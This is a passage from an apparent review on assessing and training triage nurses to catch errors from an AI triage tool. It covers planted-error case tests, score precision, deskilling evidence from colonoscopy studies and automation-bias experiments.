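Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using an F-score, a standard machine learning measure, to count following wrong advice as worse than overriding right advice. Their method is general, and triage needs a different weighting. A nurse who overrides right advice and moves a critically ill patient down does more harm than one who follows wrong advice and accepts an unnecessary upgrade, but this F-score would penalise the second nurse more. Evaluators should weight errors by how the final category is wrong, with the largest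 penalty for putting a level 1 or 2 patient in level 3 or below.

This changes how to judge the course after which nurses caught 20 more errors but rejected 90 more correct recommendations. Suppose the 20 errors involved level 2 patients whom the tool had put in level 3, and the 90 correct recommendations were for level 4 patients whom nurses moved up to level 3. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade if it had room for the extra patients. But if 20 of the 90 were level 2 patients whom nurses moved down to level 3, the course would have put as many urgent patients at risk as it protected.

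No weight is obviously correct, because the harm from over-triage depends partly on how crowded the department is. Clinicians should choose a weight before they see the results, so that they cannot pick one that makes the course look good. They should also publish the unweighted counts for readers who would choose a different weight.

### A study that isolates the effect of training

Comparing nurses before and after a course cannot show that the course changed their behaviour, because they may have improved through practice with the tool, or the second set of cases may have been easier. Comparing volunteers with nurses who declined the course cannot show this either, because the volunteers may have been more careful to begin with.

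To isolate the course's effect, researchers should randomly assign nurses to take it or not, then give both groups the same test. If trained nurses are likely to pass on what they learned to colleagues, researchers can randomise whole departments instead. The comparison group can take the course after the test.

Every nurse should receive both right and wrong recommendations during the test. Researchers can prepare two versions of each case, identical except that one has the right recommendation and the other a wrong one, and show each version to a different half of the nurses. Otherwise, the wrong recommendations might fall mostly on difficult cases, and researchers could not separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case. Nurses should get no feedback during the test, because feedback would train the comparison group as well.

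The main test is for an interaction between training and the correctness of the advice, meaning that the course changes responses to wrong advice differently from responses to right advice. The difference in d′ between the groups shows whether trained nurses are better at telling right advice from wrong, and the difference in c shows whether they are more or less sceptical in general. Researchers should also report nurses' accuracy at the tool's real error rate, because training can improve d′ but still lower accuracy if it makes nurses too sceptical.

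Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a similar design to test a change in what people saw on the screen. They asked 240 online participants to judge used-car prices with AI advice. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the AI system's separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the written specifications. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. Yet participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the researchers had recorded only how often people accepted right advice, they would have counted this as an improvement.

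A study like this is much harder to run with real patients, because researchers cannot deliberately give a nurse wrong advice about someone who may be critically ill. They can still randomise which nurses take the course, but they must wait for the tool to make its own mistakes. Those mistakes may be rare and occur mainly in difficult cases, so a low rate of justified overrides could reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as over-reliance. Comparing trained and untrained nurses is still fair if patients are also assigned to them at random. However, a department may send its sickest patients to its most experienced nurses, and researchers would have to record this and adjust for it.

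## Testing nurses before and after they start using the tool

A randomised trial can show whether a course works on average, but a hospital also has to decide whether a particular nurse is ready to use the tool. It can test her knowledge or ask her to rate herself, but to see how she uses the tool's recommendations, it has to score her decisions on prepared cases or watch her triage an actor playing a patient.

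| Assessment | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating scale | Where the nurse feels unsure | Whether she is right about herself |
| Knowledge test | Whether she knows the tool's inputs, limits and usual errors | Whether she uses that knowledge with a patient |
| Scored cases with planted tool errors | How often she accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice | How she behaves on a busy shift |
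| Observed simulation | Whether she examines the patient, rereads the entries and asks for help | Her error rate, because there is time for only a few cases |

### Self-ratings and knowledge tests

Self-rating is the usual way to assess what health workers know about AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes, found that 66 of 76 studies assessing knowledge of AI relied on it. Nursing has its own competency frameworks, which list what nurses should know and be able to do with AI. One self-assessment, based on the framework of the American Board of Nursing Artificial Intelligence, has 105 items. A scale like this can help an instructor choose topics, but it doesn't include any triage decisions.

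Self-rating items can come close to describing the skill that matters. In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, medical students rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that they could explain why an AI recommendation might not suit a specific patient. A case test would show whether they noticed the problem when given such a patient.

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge barely predict their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which German-speaking adults rated their knowledge and took a test. The average correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), by a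 separate team, also found a low correlation among 288 Taiwanese teachers, some of whom overrated themselves while others underrated themselves. If a hospital used self-ratings to decide who needed a course, it would miss the nurses who overrate their knowledge.

The people in these studies weren't triaging patients, but health workers may misjudge themselves in the same way. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 31 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists felt largely competent to judge whether an AI system's assessment was correct, but they weren't tested on this. In interviews for *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare*, some people who claimed to know a lot about AI seemed to understand it only at the level of popular science.

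Self-ratings can also mislead a hospital about its course. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 205 nursing students in which those who had taken an AI course rated their AI literacy higher than the others did (62.7 against 57.3 points). The course may have taught them something, or more confident students may have chosen it. Self-ratings can also understate a course's effect. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop changed how students used a language model more clearly than it changed their self-ratings, so a questionnaire alone would have shown little benefit.

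Unlike self-ratings, knowledge tests have right answers. Verí reports that a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI predicted people's performance on tasks with a generative AI system better than their self-ratings did. But general questions about AI are poorly suited to testing triage nurses. A 31-question test in *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* includes a question about what makes AI intelligent. A nurse could answer it correctly without knowing that her tool doesn't take a patient's skin colour into account.

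Questions about realistic work may be more useful. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compared a general test with a multiple-choice test built on work scenarios. The scenario test predicted performance on two practical tasks, while the general test was only weakly related to one. The general test was better at predicting how well people explained their choices in writing, but it didn't detect what participants had learned in a training course, which is a serious flaw in a test meant to evaluate training. A short quiz on the installed tool is still a useful first step, because a nurse who doesn't know what the tool predicts isn't ready for the case test.

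### A case test with planted errors

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that the test's designers insert on purpose. The 60-case test below is a proposal, and a hospital should try it on experienced nurses before using it to refuse anyone a login.

| Correct category | Cases | Tool is right | Tool is not urgent enough | Tool is too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
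| Level 2 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Level 3 | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Level 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Level 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 12 | 8 |

Two-thirds of the cases belong in level 2 or 3, because confusing those levels is easy and dangerous. Most of the planted errors rate patients as less urgent than they are, since these errors put patients at greatest risk. The other eight rate patients as too urgent, so that a nurse can't pass simply by raising patients' urgency. All the planted errors should copy mistakes the tool really makes, such as missing a stroke when the main complaint is "fall", so that nurses prepare for errors they will actually meet.

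Some of the errors in the test should be missing warnings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI system had failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when using the system. The study was small, but it suggests that a test containing only visibly wrong advice would miss an important weakness.

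For each case, the nurse watches a short film of the patient, reads the notes and enters a triage category. She then sees the tool's recommendation and enters her final category. A limit of two minutes per case is reasonable when nurses at work have three to five minutes, which include questioning the patient and taking measurements. The test would take two one-hour sittings. The first ten recommendations should all be right, so that she has some reason to trust the tool before it makes a mistake. Sánchez describes an experiment with radiologists that began this way.

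The test needs separate pass marks for over-reliance and under-reliance. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would get 40 of the 60 cases right, or 67%, without catching a single error. Verí recommends rules that don't let a strong score on one part make up for a weak score on another, though these rules are untested. To pass this test, a nurse might have to correct at least 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and accept at least 37 of the 40 right ones.

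The second mark is strict because, when a tool is usually right, a small share of unnecessary overrides can cancel out the benefit of the errors a nurse corrects. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, a nurse who corrects 70% of its errors has to accept about 37 of 40 right recommendations just to match the tool's accuracy. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, 33 of 40 would be enough. The hospital therefore has to set this mark based on the accuracy of its own tool.

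These figures give every error the same weight, however harmful it is. A hospital could also require more practice for any nurse who leaves a level 1 patient in level 3 or below, whatever her other scores.

In an observed simulation, an assessor can then see what films and notes leave out, such as whether the nurse touches the patient's skin, repeats a doubtful reading or calls a colleague. The assessor should score these actions rather than estimate an error rate, because an hour allows perhaps four cases. A nurse who caught all four planted errors might still catch only about half in the long run.

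### How precise the score is

Suppose a nurse catches seven of ten planted errors. Her score is 70%, but ten cases are a small sample. The 95% interval, the range of long-run rates reasonably compatible with her result, runs from about 40% to 89%, so she might be catching most errors or missing more than half.

| Errors caught | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
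| 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. They narrow slowly, because halving the width takes about four times as many cases.

Because of this uncertainty, a pass mark will misjudge some nurses. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, a nurse who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a 12% chance of failing, and one who catches only 60% has a 38% chance of passing. With a pass mark of 14 out of 20, those chances fall to 9% and 25%. Even the longer test is too unreliable for a decision about someone's job.

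The hospital could give borderline nurses another 20 planted errors, mixed with correct recommendations as before. It should combine the two results instead of taking the better one. If a nurse who catches 60% of errors can pass on either attempt, her chance of passing rises from 25% to 44%. The estimate for the whole department is much more precise, because 50 nurses with 20 planted errors each provide 1,000 decisions.

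### Why nurses are more watchful in a test

A third of the recommendations in this test are wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real tool. The radiology experiment had a similar share, with 12 wrong suggestions in the 40 cases after the opening run. Sánchez cautions that the experiment's results cannot show how large the effect would be in routine screening.

Frequent errors change how people work. Once the wrong recommendations begin in the test, any ten cases in a row will almost always include at least one. At work, if one recommendation in ten is wrong, about a third of ten-case runs will include no errors. If one in 50 is dangerously wrong, about four-fifths will include no dangerous errors. A nurse who has just caught a mistake has more reason to check the next case closely than one who has just seen 40 sensible recommendations. Nurses may also check more closely in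 the test because they know they are being tested.

The test tool may be too inaccurate to deserve much trust. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, cite research suggesting that automation starts to do more harm than good when its accuracy falls below about 70%, at least under a heavy workload. The test tool is right 67% of the time. A nurse who noticed this might also accept fewer of its correct recommendations.

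Passing the test shows that a nurse can spot errors when she is looking for them. A clear fail is more informative, because someone who misses errors when they are common is unlikely to catch them when they are rare. Hospitals can get closer to normal conditions by spreading practice cases over the year. Five cases a week for 50 weeks, with errors planted in one in ten, would give each nurse 25 errors among 250 cases. The practice cases should stay in a separate training system so that nobody mistakes an invented patient for a real one.

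### Supervised use and audit

After passing the test, a nurse could use the tool under supervision for her first 50 patients. An experienced colleague would also assess each patient and choose a category before seeing the nurse's choice or the tool's. The two would then discuss any difference, and would use the more urgent category until they agreed. Fifty patients might include only five tool errors, which is too few for a reliable score, so the colleague would watch for habits such as opening the recommendation before looking at the patient.

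Later audits have to cover accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Suppose nurses accept 9,000 recommendations in a month and override 1,000, and 450 of the accepted ones are wrong. An audit of overrides alone would miss all 450. A random sample of 200 accepted recommendations would contain about ten of the wrong ones.

Auditors can find more errors by reviewing suspicious cases as well as a random sample, such as patients who went to intensive care after a nurse accepted level 3. These cases are useful for teaching, but counting them would inflate the error rate, so auditors should estimate it only from the random sample.

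Nurses can't be expected to notice a weak tool on their own. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and could not count the cases it missed.

Sánchez suggests monitoring how often clinicians override a system, but accepts that researchers still need to test whether this is a useful safety indicator. A fall in the override rate from 12% to 4% could mean that nurses have stopped checking the tool's recommendations, or that the manufacturer has improved the tool. The random sample of accepted recommendations can help show which explanation is right.

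### Why feedback on outcomes can teach the wrong lesson

Nurses rarely learn what happened to a patient after triage. Telling them seems useful, but the triage decision can change the outcome, which makes outcomes hard to use for either feedback or scoring.

In a hypothetical example, the tool wrongly puts 100 patients in level 3. If they wait, 40 will deteriorate, but if a doctor sees them at once, only 10 will. The nurses move all 100 up to level 2, and 90 stay well. A report based on outcomes would list those 90 upgrades as unnecessary, even though the nurses prevented 30 patients from deteriorating. If the nurses acted on this report, they would override the tool less often, and more patients would come to harm.

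Outcomes can also make a poor triage decision look good. A doctor may order more tests for a patient because he was placed in level 2, or admit him as a precaution. If the hospital counts tests or admission as proof of urgency, an unnecessary upgrade will seem justified. The hospital's records also may not show that a patient collapsed after going home, because he may have been taken to another hospital.

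Feedback is safer when it uses facts that triage is unlikely to change, such as whether a patient arrived with a torn aorta. Survival is less safe to use because prompt care may affect it. When no such fact is available, the hospital can use a panel's verdict. It should report on a whole series of patients, including accepted recommendations that turned out well, so that staff don't base how they treat the tool on one memorable case.

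### Refreshers and software updates

Refresher training should give nurses more practice in judgement than in using the screen. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of airline pilots who had trained to fly by hand but spent most of their careers using automation. Their manual control was rusty but largely intact, but they had become much worse at keeping track of the plane's position and recognising failed instruments. The comparable skills for a triage nurse are noticing that a patient looks worse than the numbers and realising that an entry must be wrong.

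To decide how often to repeat the training, the hospital can retest different groups of nurses after three, six and twelve months. If scores have dropped at six months but not at three, the refresher should come between those two points. Choosing the groups at random would keep differences in experience from being mistaken for forgetting.

The hospital should retest nurses when a software update changes the tool's recommendations. Before installing the update, it can run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past patients and list everyone whose category changes. If 60 feverish children move from level 3 to level 4, nurses need to know this, and a short test should include several such cases. The hospital also has to check whether the new categories are right. If almost nothing changes, a written notice may be enough.

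### Whether clinicians lose the ability to work alone

The most discussed evidence that AI weakens clinicians' unaided skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

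The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

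*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections from published letters: the two groups of patients differed, the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the secondary results did not fall significantly. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, though chance could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, stayed the same.

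Detection was still lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. With the software on, detection was 25.3%, also lower than before its introduction. This could mean that the software only partly made up for a loss of skill, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In their reply to the letters, the researchers called the work hypothesis-generating.

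A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
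|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The study can't rule out a modest decline, and some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors also estimated polyp size by eye.

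The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm might be temporary. This is only partly reassuring for triage, because a nurse whose tool fails mid-shift is more like the Polish doctors in that she was using it recently and may still expect its help.

Evidence about beginners is also mixed. Macnamara and colleagues argue in a theoretical paper that trainees who always have AI help may never develop the skill themselves. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software later did better than those trained conventionally, but they studied only six doctors, using past records. None of this research concerns triage,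 where a nurse makes a different kind of judgement.

### Testing nurses without the tool

The colonoscopy studies are one reason to test nurses without the tool, and there are two others. To override a wrong recommendation, a nurse has to recognise for herself that the patient belongs in another category. She also has to triage without the tool when the software is down.

A hospital can't rely on nurses to report that they are losing this skill. Macnamara and colleagues argue that experts may not notice the decline because they still do the task every day and the results are still good. *AI as Teammate* (2026) says that a loss becomes visible when someone does worse on an assessment that previously showed competence. The hospital therefore has to test nurses before the tool goes live, so that it has a baseline for later results.

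The category a nurse enters before seeing the recommendation isn't quite a measure of her unaided performance, because she may look less carefully when she knows a recommendation is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. The unaided test should therefore use a separate set of cases in which the nurse knows that no recommendation will follow.

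A hospital could give every nurse 30 such cases before the tool arrives and 30 equally difficult ones a year later. Half the nurses should take the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set is easier. Prepared cases avoid one weakness of the Polish study, in which the patients could have differed between the two periods. If possible, nurses in a department that doesn't use the tool should take the same tests, to show whether scores would have changed without it.

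The results will be more useful for judging the department than for judging individual nurses. If the share of correct decisions fell from 80% to 75%, the hospital could estimate the drop to within about three percentage points by testing 40 nurses, assuming each decision is independent. For a single nurse, the margin would be about 21 points, so a five-point drop could easily be due to chance.

If the department's scores fall, the hospital can schedule practice without the tool. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend regularly working or running simulations with the AI system off, and auditing performance separately with and without it. American aviation authorities similarly advise pilots to fly by hand from time to time. For triage, simulation is safer than turning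 the tool off with real patients if the tool catches emergencies that nurses miss.

Some declines in skill don't need correcting. According to the letter, clinicians may practise one part of a task less because a reliable tool has taken it over, which frees their attention for other things. A hospital might accept that its nurses have become slightly worse at separating level 4 from level 5, but it should not accept a decline in recognising level 2 patients, because they are most at risk when the tool is wrong and nobody overrides it.

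## Laboratory experiments on training people to use fallible advice

A hospital can use planted errors for teaching as well as testing. In failure-exposure training, people practise with a tool that makes mistakes and get feedback on whether they caught them. Psychologists have tried this in the laboratory, mostly with students running simulated machinery. It has reduced over-reliance among people who had already been warned that the tool could fail, but the benefit seems limited to the kind of mistake they saw in training.

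### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning with practice. Engineering students in Berlin managed a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading appeared only when clicked and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of what each student looked at. The students also had two side tasks to keep them busy.

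The triage tool KATE has two functions similar to the aid's. It recommends a category and separately warns of sepsis. An operator or nurse can rely too much on either function.

All the students first spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day, they practised with it for an hour. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, it worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and an experimenter told them every 20 minutes how many faults they had detected. All the diagnoses during practice were correct.

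The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a false diagnosis for the 14th. The analysis included 23 students.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
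| Followed the false diagnosis | About the same in both groups (74% overall) | |

Students who had experienced missed alarms kept a closer watch when nothing seemed wrong, and far fewer of them made an omission error at the first missed alarm. But the groups were tiny. The percentages correspond to about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, with 95% intervals of 49% to 94% and 5% to 48%. The benefit is probably real, but it could be much smaller than the raw difference.

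The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm, probably because the warned group had learned from the first one what the others had learned during practice. One failure may therefore be enough to change people's behaviour. In an emergency department, though, the first missed alarm may involve a patient with sepsis, so it is better for nurses to experience it in a simulation.

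Practice with missed alarms had no visible effect on commission errors. Every student had worked through two missed alarms in the test before the false diagnosis appeared, yet about three-quarters accepted the diagnosis. The experiment had too few students to detect a moderate difference between the groups. But the high overall acceptance rate suggests that discovering the aid could miss alarms had not made students wary of its diagnoses.

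Students who rejected the false diagnosis had already been checking the aid more carefully. On the first nine faults, they opened 89% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 49% for students who later followed the false diagnosis. But about a fifth of the students who followed it had opened every reading needed to refute it.

### Why each kind of failure needs its own practice

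Bahner and colleagues summarise a companion experiment by the same research group, in which students saw false diagnoses during practice instead of missed alarms. These students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid was silent. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, though it mirrors the findings for missed alarms.

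Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each function of an automated system and the ways each can fail. For a triage tool, nurses would need to practise with cases where it assigns the wrong category and cases where it fails to give a warning. A course that covered only bad recommendations could leave them as likely as before to overlook sepsis in a confused, feverish man when the tool gives no warning.

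It is less clear how many kinds of failure a course must cover separately. Neither experiment tested whether practice with recommendations that are not urgent enough also helps people catch ones that are too urgent, so a course should include both. Bahner and colleagues note a continuing dispute about simple alarms, over whether one kind of error affects both how people respond when the alarm sounds and how much they trust it when it is silent, or only one of these.

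If practice time is short, it may be better to spend more of it on wrong recommendations than on missing ones. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a reliable decision aid and then made it fail for the first time. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did.

### How long the effect of a failure lasts

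A larger experiment in Berlin tested what happens when people see the aid fail early and then work well. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gave a fuller account. The 88 engineering students had learned to handle faults by hand and passed a test of that skill. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

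Half the students then received a false diagnosis at the start of the main session. The aid next gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a false one. Overall, nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure (20%) followed this last false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5%).

| | Followed the final false diagnosis after five correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
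|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Students who had seen the early failure also checked more carefully. Over the longer session, they opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and took no measurably longer to decide. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered, but they did not check less as it recovered. Manzey and colleagues infer that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. A hospital that surveyed nurses' trust a few weeks after a course could therefore wrongly conclude that the course's effect had worn off.

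The evidence that the benefit lasts is weaker for errors than for checking. Nearly all the difference in errors came from the students who saw only five correct diagnoses. Among those who saw 20, three students in one group and two in the other made errors, which is too few to show whether the protection lasted. A triage nurse could see 20 correct recommendations in one shift, which is one reason to spread planted errors over the year.

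In this experiment, the failure came at the start of the session rather than during a course, so it tested the effect of experience with the aid more than a training method. However, an instructor could stage a similar failure in a simulation.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Some of the Berlin students checked the right readings and still followed false advice. Manzey and colleagues found evidence that these students looked at the readings without paying attention to what they showed. Another possible explanation is that they noticed the readings contradicted the advice but trusted the aid anyway.

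In another experiment in the same paper, 18 students followed the aid's first false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened everything they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error had spent much longer than usual on the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while the 11 had spent no longer on them than on readings that agreed with the aid.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the final decision and asked each student what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the aid's false diagnosis, six had not checked every necessary reading. Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four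 had trouble recalling the readings.

A nurse who rereads a patient's entries before accepting a recommendation can still glance at a pulse of 128 and press "agree" without considering what it means. An instructor could ask her to say what each important reading suggests about urgency, because it is harder to say "128, too fast for a sprained wrist" without thinking than to tick a box. None of these experiments tested this, but their results show that counting which fields a nurse opened is a poor measure of how well she checked.

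### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The most influential statement against training comes from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They conclude that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Taken literally, these conclusions imply that a compulsory course on over-reliance would be a waste of time.

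The claim about training appears to rest mainly on two simulated-flight experiments from one research programme. In one, reported in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the aid improved professional pilots' performance. The other experiment used students, and its results favour training more than the review's conclusion implies.

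*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes that experiment in detail. The 144 students, working alone or in pairs, kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. They received one of three kinds of training.

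| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learned how over-reliance causes omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Explaining the two types of error to students reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. Merely ordering students to check did not reduce them significantly, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version of the study, reports the same difference between the two types of error.

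Adding a second person did not help either. Pairs made as many errors of both types as students working alone, even though both members were told to monitor the system. The co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems and could see the aid's advice from the start, so the result may not apply to a colleague who examines the patient first.

Parasuraman and Manzey are right if "prevented" means eliminated, since students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions after the most effective briefing. But their wording is misleading if it suggests that training has no effect. The briefing reduced one type of error, and the training in the Berlin experiments reduced both types in different ways. Two years after the review, Manzey and his co-authors suggested that experiencing failures might be an effective countermeasure and recommended considering it in training.

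Training is likely to fall short when automation bias comes from divided attention. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to competition for attention when people have several tasks at once. If a nurse is watching the waiting room while triaging a patient, knowing about automation bias won't give her more attention to spare. A hospital may need to reduce interruptions as well as run a course.

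Another of Skitka's experiments shows that general distrust of an aid may do little to prevent errors. Students with an aid estimated that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the real figure was 94%, yet they still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students working without an aid. Students with the aid who thought it erred more often did make fewer errors, but this correlation may partly reflect who was paying attention.

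### Teaching with selected examples

The Berlin researchers chose their examples of failure by hand. An instructor preparing a course on a triage tool would have thousands of past cases to choose from, and the most dramatic failures may teach little about the patients nurses see every day. *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses the examples.

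The algorithm starts with an assumption about when the person relies on the AI model, such as "always". It also assumes that someone who studies an example will apply its lesson to similar cases and keep their old habit for the rest. For each possible example, it estimates how many decisions would improve if the person did this. It selects the example with the largest gain, updates its assumption about when the person relies on the model, and repeats the process.

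This differs from collecting the tool's worst mistakes, as an invented triage example shows. Suppose nurses currently accept every recommendation, and the hospital knows how often the tool and unaided nurses are each right about patients in three past groups.

| Patients | Tool right | Nurses right without the tool | Gain if nurses decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 older people who have fallen | 40 | 60 | 20 |
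| 60 children with a fever | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| 50 adults with vague dizziness | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The algorithm would start with an older person who has fallen. The tool is least accurate for dizzy adults, but the algorithm would not choose one because nurses are no better at triaging them and would gain nothing from rejecting the tool's advice. If nurses began by distrusting the tool, the algorithm would instead pick cases where the tool does better than they do, so selected examples can also address under-reliance. The hospital would need to know how nurses perform without the tool, which it could learn from a baseline test.

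Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks), who answered questions about written passages with an AI model's help. The workers attempted each teaching example, saw the right answer and some similar examples, and wrote down what they had learned about when to trust the model.

Only about half of the taught workers wrote an accurate lesson. Those who did later answered about 63% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for those who wrote an inaccurate one and 57% for workers who had the model's help but no teaching. The taught workers therefore averaged about 58 or 59%, barely more than the untaught ones. Those who wrote an accurate lesson may also have been more attentive from the start, so the lesson may not have caused their higher score.

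In a later version, the researchers explained the lesson to people instead of leaving them to work it out. For *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI model when they shouldn't, or didn't rely on it when they should. A language model then described each group in words, for example as pictures of a motorway at night. Participants practised on examples from each group, then saw the right answer, the description, and figures on how well people and the AI model did on such cases.

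The researchers tested the training on two tasks. It raised participants' accuracy by about five percentage points when they looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, but had no clear effect when they answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's explanations already gave people clues about whether to trust its answers. That may not hold for triage, where a fluent explanation can make a wrong urgency level more convincing.

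Another group received advice on when to use or ignore the AI model while they worked, but had no practice beforehand. They did worse and took longer. A hospital that adds a line such as "less reliable for falls in older patients" to the tool's screen should therefore test that line first, and not assume it can replace practice.

### Telling people how a system errs

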